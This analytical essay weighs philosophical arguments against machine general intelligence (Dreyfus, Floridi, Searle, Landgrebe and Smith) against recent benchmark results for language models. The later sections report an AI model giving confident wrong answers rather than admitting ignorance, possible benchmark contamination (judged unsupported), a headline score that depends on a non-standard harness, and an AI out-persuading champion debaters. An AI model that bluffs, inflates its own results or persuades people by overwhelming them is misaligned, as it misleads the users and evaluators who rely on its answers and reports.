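The objection is older than Moravec's calculations. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the young field of AI and found a pattern of quick success, bold forecasts and unexpected difficulty. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 a program he had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

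Progress in machine translation followed a similar pattern. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on the work. The programs still couldn't use context to choose the right translation of a word. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

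Two researchers nevertheless claimed tangible progress, which they defined as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Bar-Hillel. Calling an early success a first step assumes that further steps of the same kind lead to the goal.

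We can't detect this mistake by counting doublings. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, roughly 13 million times the height of a 30-metre tree. If climbers found a tree twice as tall every 18 months, they would reach the moon after just under 24 doublings, in about 35 years. We reject this forecast because we know that trees never grow much above 100 metres, a fact the formula doesn't include.

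Dreyfus also had a reason to expect a limit in AI. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece, because cues from all over the board make that area look interesting. Dreyfus called this zeroing in. After zeroing in, the player starts counting out, or working through possible moves and replies. The programs Dreyfus reviewed could only count out, and the number of possibilities soon overwhelmed them. He thought people also had special ways of telling essential features from accidental ones and of tolerating ambiguity. He concluded that machines that did these things would have to be "of an entirely different sort" from digital computers.

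Chess didn't turn out as Dreyfus expected. Deep Blue became good enough largely by counting out, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves before the search examines them, which looks a lot like zeroing in, and it runs on digital hardware. Dreyfus also argued that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968) mocked this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and robots have since played ping-pong against people.

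Moravec's account of slow laboratory computers offers another explanation for the stagnation that Dreyfus saw. It seems mostly right for chess, where faster machines ended the stagnation. Faster machines weren't enough for Go, where programs became strong only after researchers added learning. Dreyfus was right to doubt that more search would always be enough, but wrong about what had to be added.

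Dreyfus's comparison supports only the weak form of the tool argument. People reached the moon by rocket less than four years after he published it. Chalmers also points out that Dreyfus allows that the brain may be another kind of mechanical system, perhaps one like a neural network, and people might be able to build such a system.

### Floridi's zeros and turkeys

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks growing computer power will not produce minds. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) credits present and foreseeable smart technologies with "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and argues that adding zeros only gives zero. Doubling zero twenty times does give zero, so his argument depends on whether the intelligence of these technologies really is zero to begin with.

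In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi argues that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand our own brains so poorly. This means people can't yet write a plan for such a machine, but they might still produce one, because evolution produced brains without understanding anything, and AlphaZero's makers didn't have to know which moves were good. In another essay, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he says a machine like Deep Blue lacks even the intelligence of a mouse, because it has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions. Moravec rated the same machine's chess hardware at a thirtieth of a human brain. The two men agree about what Deep Blue could do but disagree about whether doing it counts as intelligence.

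Floridi also warns that exponential growth often stops. He quotes *The Economist*, which noted that the average American turkey had grown from 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30, and jokingly projected that turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. Many real quantities follow an S-shaped curve. A quantity with a ceiling of 100 might run 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84. Someone who saw only the first four values would reasonably conclude that it was doubling.

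This is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, but it doesn't show where progress will level off. AlphaZero's playing strength also levelled off, but at a level far above that of any person.

Floridi finds true AI utterly implausible but accepts that it is logically possible, so he does not defend the strong form. He also expects machines to take on more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability. He calls this agency without intelligence. His argument is therefore about superior understanding, and it allows for machines that get better results than people at nearly everything.

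### Searle's reply to Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would soon vastly exceed people in intelligence. He counted about 32 doublings of speed and capacity since the 1940s, a factor of roughly 4 billion, and expected some new technology to take over when silicon chips reached their limits in about 2020. Kurzweil admitted that people would need the formulas that underlie intelligence as well as computing power, but he thought they were likely to find those formulas within a few decades.

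John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. For the sake of argument, he granted all Kurzweil's claims about computing power and what computers would be able to do, but he denied that any of this brought a conscious machine even slightly closer. He argued that the man in his Chinese room could also win chess games without knowing it, and that a faster machine would only match the symbols faster.

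Searle proposed proceeding as engineers did with the artificial heart. They found out what a heart does and built a device that does it by other means. Nobody yet knows how the brain produces consciousness, so nobody knows what to build, and faster chips don't supply that knowledge. Neural networks didn't change his mind, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a network can.

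Searle also separated two senses of "intelligence". In one sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks, and a calculator isn't intelligent at all because it has no mental life. In the other sense, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it produces better results for its users. Searle doesn't object to this second use, which he regards as a metaphor. If his argument succeeds, it therefore refutes the forecast that computing power alone will produce conscious minds, but not the forecast that machines will produce better results than people.

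Moravec would not accept that division. He agrees that a robot will look like a mere machine to the engineers who know its workings, but points out that a brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope either. He takes performance as the evidence of a mind, and cites Kasparov, who found an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue.

Kasparov's impression is rather weak evidence, since he also worried that people behind the scenes were helping the machine. Much simpler programs have made a similar impression. Time describes the stir over ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. When a patient told the program that it was like her father in some ways, it replied with a question about what resemblance she saw. Performance can be evidence of a mind, but a few striking exchanges or moves provide little of it.

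### How to tell a tree from a ladder

Steady progress doesn't show that a method will reach its goal, because someone climbing a tree to reach the moon also makes steady progress until the top. The best evidence would be an explanation of why the method works. Rocket engineers could calculate the speed needed to reach the moon, and they knew that a rocket doesn't need air to push against. In chess, people understood why more speed should help. Moravec had no comparable explanation for intelligence in general, only a correlation between computing power and a handful of skills, most of them in vision.

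Even without an explanation, researchers could test the forecast by listing tasks that a system fails, increasing only its computing power, and seeing whether the failures disappear. They would need to choose the tasks beforehand, because otherwise either side could pick cases that suited it. The Go program KataGo gives a discouraging result, since about 2,400 times as much search only reduced its losses to the ring attack from 97% of games to 72%. Such a small improvement suggests that more computing power may not be enough to eliminate the failure.

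It would also help to know whether extra computing power brings abilities that nobody aimed for. Exploring ten million times as many lines of play made chess programs champions, but it didn't enable them to hold a conversation or even play draughts. People wrote separate programs for the other abilities in Moravec's landscape. If one system kept improving at tasks it had never been trained for, solely because it had more computation, that would be considerably better evidence that computing power leads towards minds, though progress might still stop short of them. Neither Dreyfus in 1965 nor Moravec in 1998 had a system general enough to test this.

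## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that no computer can match human intelligence

Dreyfus suspected that digital computers, like trees, can only grow so far, but he couldn't prove it. Jobst Landgrebe, a physician and biochemist who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, believe that they can. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. Their argument runs as follows:

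1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
2. To match human intelligence, a computer would have to emulate the system that produces it, the human brain and nervous system.
3. That system is complex, in a technical sense of the word.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to emulate it.
5. So no computer can match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith give the most technical defence of the strong form of the tool argument, and unlike Briggs's, theirs doesn't need an immaterial intellect. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they describe their position as strict materialism. In an interview with Dormehl (2022), *Why AI will never rule the world*, Landgrebe said that if people perfectly understood how each molecule of the brain works, they could probably replicate it on a computer, but he thinks they will never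 have the equations.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour follows from explicit equations. Clockwork is a logic system, and so is every computer program, however long. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, explains their seven marks of a complex system:

- Its parts come and go, and its boundaries shift.
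- Different parts interact in different ways, and a part can change its function.
- Several basic physical forces act at once.
- Averages do not capture its behaviour.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving, and so does the range of states it can be in.
- Small differences at the start can become large ones later, which is called chaos.

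The weather is a good example because the sun keeps driving it, and melting sea ice or a growing city changes the conditions under which the air moves. A forecaster can't study the air over Scotland as if nothing outside it mattered, the way an engineer can study a clock.

Chaos is easy to see in a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Suppose an error in measuring its starting angle doubles every second. An error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about one degree in ten seconds, and after twenty seconds the forecast is worthless. Forecasting ten seconds further ahead would require measuring the starting angle about a thousand times more precisely.

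The mark about averages depends on the idea of an *ergodic* process, in which following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. If four people start with $100 each and get the four possible results of two rounds, they finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, but a player who has had 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has 52 cents.

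The next step of a complex system can also depend on the distant past, not only on the last step or two. Someone may take offence at a harmless remark because of a quarrel twenty years earlier.

A learning program's low error in training predicts low error in future only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same mixture of cases in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour has no fixed distribution to sample from, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later. The Go program KataGo illustrates the danger, since it lost games involving ring-shaped positions that it had rarely met in training.

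But the gambling example shows that a non-ergodic process can be very easy to model, because two numbers and a coin toss describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that real complex systems lack such regularity. Their argument therefore depends on human behaviour having few recurring patterns, but it clearly has a great many. People also learn from the past without a guarantee that the future will resemble it.

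### Why conversation matters so much

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish two kinds of intelligence. *Primal* intelligence, which people share with higher animals, is the ability to deal with a new situation suddenly and without trial and error, as a parrot might when it finds an unfamiliar kind of food. Only people have *objectifying* intelligence, which lets them step back from their surroundings and see themselves, other people and things as objects with their own properties and powers. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) connects objectifying intelligence with long-term planning, abstraction and introspection.

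By this standard, a program can play Go better than anyone without being more intelligent than anyone. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can be superior at such narrow tasks, but they deny that machines have even the primal kind of intelligence. The condition about trial and error is rather strict, since it would exclude much of what engineers and scientists do when they face a new problem.

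Conversation constantly requires objectifying intelligence, because each speaker has to treat the other as someone with separate knowledge and intentions, which may change with every remark. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the book's claim that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Even judging how long to pause can require understanding the whole situation. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, repeats Landgrebe and Smith's example that the right length differs between a memorial dinner, a cocktail party and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and changes again if the other person looks at his phone.

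They also argue that nobody could collect enough conversations to train a machine. If each remark could be any of a thousand sensible ones, a conversation of four remarks could go a trillion ways. But Go has more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms, and AlphaZero mastered it after seeing a tiny fraction of them. A learning program doesn't need to see every case if the cases have enough in common. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the rules of Go stay the same, while people change what they are talking about and what they want from a conversation as it goes on. This seems a better reason for doubt than the number of possible conversations.

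In *ChatGPT*, Smith (2023) adds that a machine would have to predict people's behaviour very reliably to take an intelligent part in a conversation. This requirement seems too demanding, since friends often talk perfectly well with no idea what the other will say next.

### Impossible or only unknown

Landgrebe and Smith say they mean *impossible* in the mathematical sense, and compare their claim with the limits that Turing proved for his machines. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that they give no such proof. Turing showed that a machine that could correctly predict whether any program will ever stop would lead to a contradiction, because someone could use it to build a program that does the opposite of what the machine predicts. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the idea of a computer with human intelligence.

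According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith claim that complex systems can't be modeled, but support only the weaker claim that nobody knows how to model them. He points to their many references to "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines and none exist in nature, whereas billions of human brains do.

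In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

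Landgrebe and Smith answer that the obstacle is permanent because it comes from human limitations. Landgrebe told Dormehl that the structure of our brains allows only limited models of nature, and both think mathematics can capture only what is regular. They may be right, but this is a conjecture about human abilities and not a theorem. Their 2026 paper shows that they do not think a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once someone knows its equations and starting conditions, but they think nobody can obtain these for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. Turing's limit, by contrast, would remain however much anyone knew, so Rapaport seems to be right about the meaning of "impossible".

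Landgrebe and Smith are left with the argument that emulating a brain is extremely hard, and there is good evidence for that. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Researchers had mapped all the connections between them, yet in 2023 they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour. This is a reason to doubt Chalmers's expectation that people will in time emulate a human brain, though it doesn't show that they never will.

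Simon thinks that Landgrebe and Smith also confuse predicting what a particular system will do with simulating how systems of that kind behave. Chaos prevents only the first. A forecaster may be unable to say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but a computer model can still behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, a computer can't follow a real double pendulum for long, but it can easily draw a swinging one that looks just like a real one. Likewise, someone who wanted to preserve a particular woman's mind might need an exact copy of her brain, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone.

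Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program can produce output that resembles a complex system's in some respects without being a complex system. This is true of the drawn pendulum, but whether it matters depends on which respects the program reproduces. They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world and couldn't forecast that world. But every person's life also follows only one path, and the simulation would be as intelligent as the person.

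### Results without emulation

A computer might match a brain without emulating one, just as aeroplanes outfly birds without having feathers. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that we still don't understand feathers, "but we can fly". If this comparison holds, step 2 of the argument is false and the difficulty of modelling brains matters much less.

Rapaport distinguishes *simulation*, which gets the same results by any method, from *emulation*, which also uses the same method. A pocket calculator simulates a clerk doing sums without emulating her, and Deep Blue played chess without copying how Kasparov thought. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want only simulation.

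Landgrebe and Smith (2023) are suspicious of such comparisons because they think AI researchers redefine words to suit themselves. In *Why machines do not understand*, they imagine someone who defines flying as moving in the air, then jumps up and down shouting "See, I am flying!" This is a fair criticism of anyone who sets an easy test and declares victory, but it doesn't apply to an aeroplane, which can cross oceans even though it doesn't match a bird in other ways.

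Landgrebe and Smith's more serious answer is that people have evolved to cope with complex systems, including the weather, markets and other people, and a machine that equalled us would have to cope with them too. They think a program built on a fixed model can't. Simon replies that if coping with a hurricane means predicting it accurately, people can't cope either. If it means something more modest, like boarding up the windows in time, rough models are enough, and computer forecasts are among the best tools people have for it.

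Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon attacked was flawed, but denied that it was theirs. In their view, people don't cope with their surroundings by computing models of them. But if a creature can cope without an accurate model of its surroundings, the lack of one is no longer a reason why a machine must fail.

Landgrebe and Smith would say that a computer has nothing but models. But "model" is ambiguous. A program needs an exact description of what it does, which is different from an exact description of the world. A thermostat keeps a room warm although nobody can calculate the path of every air current in it. It measures the temperature, responds, and measures again, so it corrects its errors without having to predict them. Coping with people is far harder, and feedback may not be enough for it. But Landgrebe and Smith need to show that it isn't enough, and they can't do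 so by pointing out that the air or the brain is hard to model.

Landgrebe and Smith sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than people meet. They ask for self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that a car with fewer serious accidents than a human driver would be good enough. He suspects throughout that they are asking for a perfect copy of human intelligence. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, since nobody knows how to emulate even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. This answers the complaint about perfection, but it again addresses only whether machines can emulate intelligence.

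### When the users lose their skills

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland is the most sympathetic of these critics. He agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible and thinks their book shows that Dreyfus was basically right. He rejects only the conclusion in its title, that machines will never rule the world, because he thinks machines without general intelligence could still come to dominate our lives through their effects on the people who use them.

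One of his examples is the passenger ship Royal Majesty, which sailed from Bermuda to Boston in 1995 with the most modern satellite navigation. About an hour into the voyage, the antenna moved out of position and the system began to give wrong signals. The ship drifted off course for thirty hours. An officer didn't see an important buoy, but he trusted the equipment and didn't report that he had missed it. The ship ran aground on a sandbank.

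Fjelland's point affects the comparison between tools and people, since a machine can overtake its users without improving if they get worse. Calculators may have slightly weakened people's mental arithmetic in this way. Landgrebe and Smith grant that drivers are losing the ability to read maps, but they regard this as a question about the value of technology, separate from whether anyone can create intelligence. That is reasonable as far as their own claim goes, because people who could no longer navigate would be worse at it than their machines, but the machines would be no more intelligent than before.

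### The claim about language after ChatGPT

The emphasis on conversation was bold because it gave critics something to test. Landgrebe (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already argued that no machine could master human dialogue in general, though one might do so in very restricted contexts. When customers asked him for chatbots, he told them chatbots wouldn't work. The book appeared in September 2022. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that answers questions on almost any subject.

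Landgrebe and Smith have not withdrawn the claim. Smith admits that ChatGPT looked general, but he counts it as narrow AI because it responds only to a fixed picture of the world, which its training data define much as software defines the world of a video game. He notes that it answered well about J. K. Rowling but invented facts about the Hungarian philosopher J. K. Nyíri, who appears far less often on the internet. Fixing such errors, he argues, wouldn't bring AGI any closer, because each new version would still respond only to a fixed world. This describes a model that works only from its training reasonably well, but it fits less well once a system can look up today's news or run a program and read the result.

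In their 2023 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that language models have syntax but no grasp of meaning, and that only human readers give the output meaning. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) has the same core argument and still includes a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". In 2026 they again list dialogue among the abilities they say no program can reproduce, and describe language models as partial models that yield mostly correct syntax.

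Saying that language models have only syntax seems to understate what they do. "The Tuesday ate seven prime numbers" has correct syntax, but language models rarely give answers like it. Landgrebe and Smith use the word very broadly. In *Why machines do not understand*, they accept that a model can capture patterns such as synonyms and family relationships, but they count these as syntax. They can define the word that way, but if "syntax" includes whatever lets a program answer well, having only syntax no longer limits what the program can do. Their claim is then about understanding, much like Searle's, and it leaves open the possibility that machines could get better results than we do.

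Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that answering questions isn't mastery of dialogue. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell whether a person or a machine is replying. Language models have passed short versions, but *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that these were very simple and that the human judges did poorly. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that models do well on standard tests partly because they have already seen the answers in training. But an hour-long conversation on any subject the user likes is hardly a "highly restricted" context, and Landgrebe's advice to his customers looks mistaken in hindsight.

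Landgrebe and Smith say that mastery of language is sufficient for AGI, so they would have to accept a machine that achieved it as their equal. It is therefore important to specify beforehand what would count as mastery. They have named two tasks that they think no machine can do: looking after young children in a playground, and silencing a heckler with a witty reply. The second would be easier to set up as a test.

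## Language models and tests of intellectual ability

Researchers have now tried language models on most kinds of intellectual work that can be done in text. The same trained network can prove a theorem, repair a computer program, summarise a contract and talk someone through a divorce. Defenders of the strong form of the tool argument therefore can't dismiss language models as useless outside a single job, as they can the calculator and Deep Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists results in mathematics, programming, biology, medicine and office work. We should treat the figures with some caution because they come from the company that sells the model, but no earlier kind of machine could have attempted the whole list.

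### What the training supplies

A language model's makers usually train it in three stages:

1. The network learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. If it gave "case" a probability of 0.2 after "the judge dismissed the", and "case" was right, the error is 1.61. At p = 0.5 it would be only 0.69.
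2. People compare the model's replies and choose the better ones, and further training makes replies of that kind more likely.
3. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical questions or short programs. Training then reinforces the attempts that ended in a right answer.

People designed the network and supplied the text, preferences and problems used to train it, but nobody wrote rules for French grammar, contract law or multiplying 17 by 23. A network that can multiply is better at predicting what follows "17 times 23 is", so the first stage of training rewards multiplication even though nobody planned to teach it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that AI companies employ thousands of people, often in low-income countries, to give feedback.

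Halpern's phrase "preserved human thought" fits the third stage least well, because in that stage people supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but not necessarily the method.

Researchers disagree about what the first stage can achieve. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that a network can't predict text very well without learning about the world that the text describes. She also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Their claim is the strong form of the tool argument, applied to one type of machine. It has become hard to test because the leading models also learn from images and the results of running programs.

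### From a school test to FrontierMath

In 2021 OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a set of school word problems. A group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Models improved quickly afterwards. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* suggests this is because an answer in mathematics is right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes.

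FrontierMath is a much harder test that the research organisation Epoch AI compiled from problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can write out its reasoning and run Python programs, and must then submit code that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

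When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for that model's successor. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. The score excludes two public problems out of the 43 in that version, so Astra solved 40 of 41.

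The corrections explain little of this rise. Epoch repaired twelve of the original fifty problems and removed seven. Even if no model could have received credit for any of those nineteen, a score of 5% on all fifty would have been only about 8% on the other thirty-one.

A more worrying possibility is that OpenAI's models were trained on the answers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, along with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. If the models had been trained on the 28, they should have done better on those. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the ones it couldn't, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. With so few problems, the difference may be chance, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

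Leaked answers have distorted other tests. Mitchell describes a programming test in which GPT-4 did extremely well on problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unlike a FrontierMath problem, an open problem has no known answer that a model could have memorised. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, and in August 2026 a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed 652 of them as unsolved. Because a model can produce a long, convincing but mistaken argument, researchers often require a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

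Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that the system ran several AI agents in parallel and coordinated them with an evolutionary algorithm. The developers then tried a much simpler agent, in which a language model proposed proofs and Lean, a proof checker, checked them. It also solved all nine problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

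Some Erdős problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 that Bloom chose for their difficulty and importance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch later gave Astra larger budgets and repeated attempts, which brought the total to five. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed.

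Two out of 68 is a better result than it sounds, because Bloom picked only problems that nobody had solved. Few of the best mathematicians would expect to settle one in three days for $300. The score also depends partly on skill at writing Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its ordinary proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A mathematician can cite a deep result in a sentence, but someone writing in Lean may have to prove it from the beginning.

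Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that this model produced 372 results on open problems, almost all with a single agent and a single prompt. Epoch complains that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results, which makes it hard to judge how often the models fail.

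Mathematicians also have trouble following the proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

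Machine-generated proofs complicate the claim that all the understanding belongs to the user. A shopkeeper with an abacus knows what her sum means, but a machine can now produce a correct proof before any person understands why it works. Either the machine understands the proof, or nobody does yet. A defender of the tool argument can consistently say that nobody does, but must then accept that a machine can find new mathematical truths without understanding them.

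### Typed arguments against champion debaters

Persuasion requires dealing with people, which Landgrebe and Smith thought especially hard for machines. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation about it with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

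The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion relative to the control group, and how many points further the AI moved it.

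| Persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

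The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to have come from giving people far more information in the same conversation.

Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. By that standard, the experiment showed that the AI was about as good as coached champions but could write more. Under the strong form, though, a tool can't even be our equal, so a tie with world-class debaters is still evidence against it, at least if persuading people counts as intellectual work.

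The results apply only to typed conversation. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, but the canvassers were probably more used to talking to people than typing to them. People can also be persuasive about things they don't understand, so changing minds is weak evidence of understanding the issues better.

### Rejected papers and miscounted kiwis

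Results are worse for research that no computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both write-ups and rejected them.

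Two cases can't establish much, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives, most of which are written by people. The reviewers had also answered the questions themselves, which may have made them prefer their own approach. Still, they were experts judging work in their own area, and the agents' failures included not following instructions as well as making poor research decisions.

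The contrast with mathematics may exist simply because nobody has an automatic test of whether a research paper is worth reading. Mitchell quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles real professional work. She also recalls Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better than people. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, whose job involves much more than classifying pictures.

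Language models have also made mistakes that no competent adult would make. Mitchell gives a problem from a test by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, though five of them are rather small. The small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models in the test did substantially worse on problems with such irrelevant details added than on the original versions.

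Those were models of 2025 or earlier, and developers often fix well-known mistakes. Older models, for example, said that "strawberry" has two r's. This error is less revealing than it looks, because models receive text in chunks rather than as separate letters. But Mitchell, writing in June 2026, says that strange failures have persisted as models have improved.

A related weakness is that Astra still often gives a wrong answer when it should say it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measured its hallucination rate on knowledge questions at 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model. The rate covers only questions the model doesn't get right, so if Astra gets 60 out of 100 right, it gives a wrong answer to about 20 of the other 40 instead of saying it doesn't know. People bluff too, but a person who knew as much as Astra and bluffed this often would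 be frustrating to work with.

Like the ring attack on KataGo, such mistakes suggest that a model can lack a general idea that people have, even while outperforming them on difficult problems. Mitchell quotes Sutskever's view that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, a high score on one set of problems is weaker evidence of how a model will perform on others than the same score would be for a person.

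### Tests with and without tools

The tools a machine is allowed to use during a test can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer moves. As MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* points out, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with a different one. Both results came out on the same day.

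OpenAI's announcement gives only the higher score. In a footnote, OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and that these changes don't target this test. The settings affect how the model keeps track of its earlier work. The network was the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it.

The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they can all use the standard harness. The higher score may be fairer for comparing it with people, since they can remember what they tried ten minutes ago. The best model scored less than 1% when the test came out in March 2026, so improved models account for more of the rise than the new harness does. This weakens a possible defense of the weak form, that better record-keeping was the "something else" that had to be added.

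Tools help with mathematics too. Our World in Data notes that FrontierMath scores reflect ability with computational tools, not just pen and paper. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the only system that could search the web solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. Web access probably explains most of the difference, though the systems also differed in other ways.

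Mathematicians use computers and look things up, and few could do their best work without at least a pencil. Some people will feel that a machine with Python and a library isn't really showing its own ability, but the same objection would also apply to the mathematicians. Testing both without any tools would be fair, but it would measure how well they work in conditions that neither normally works in.

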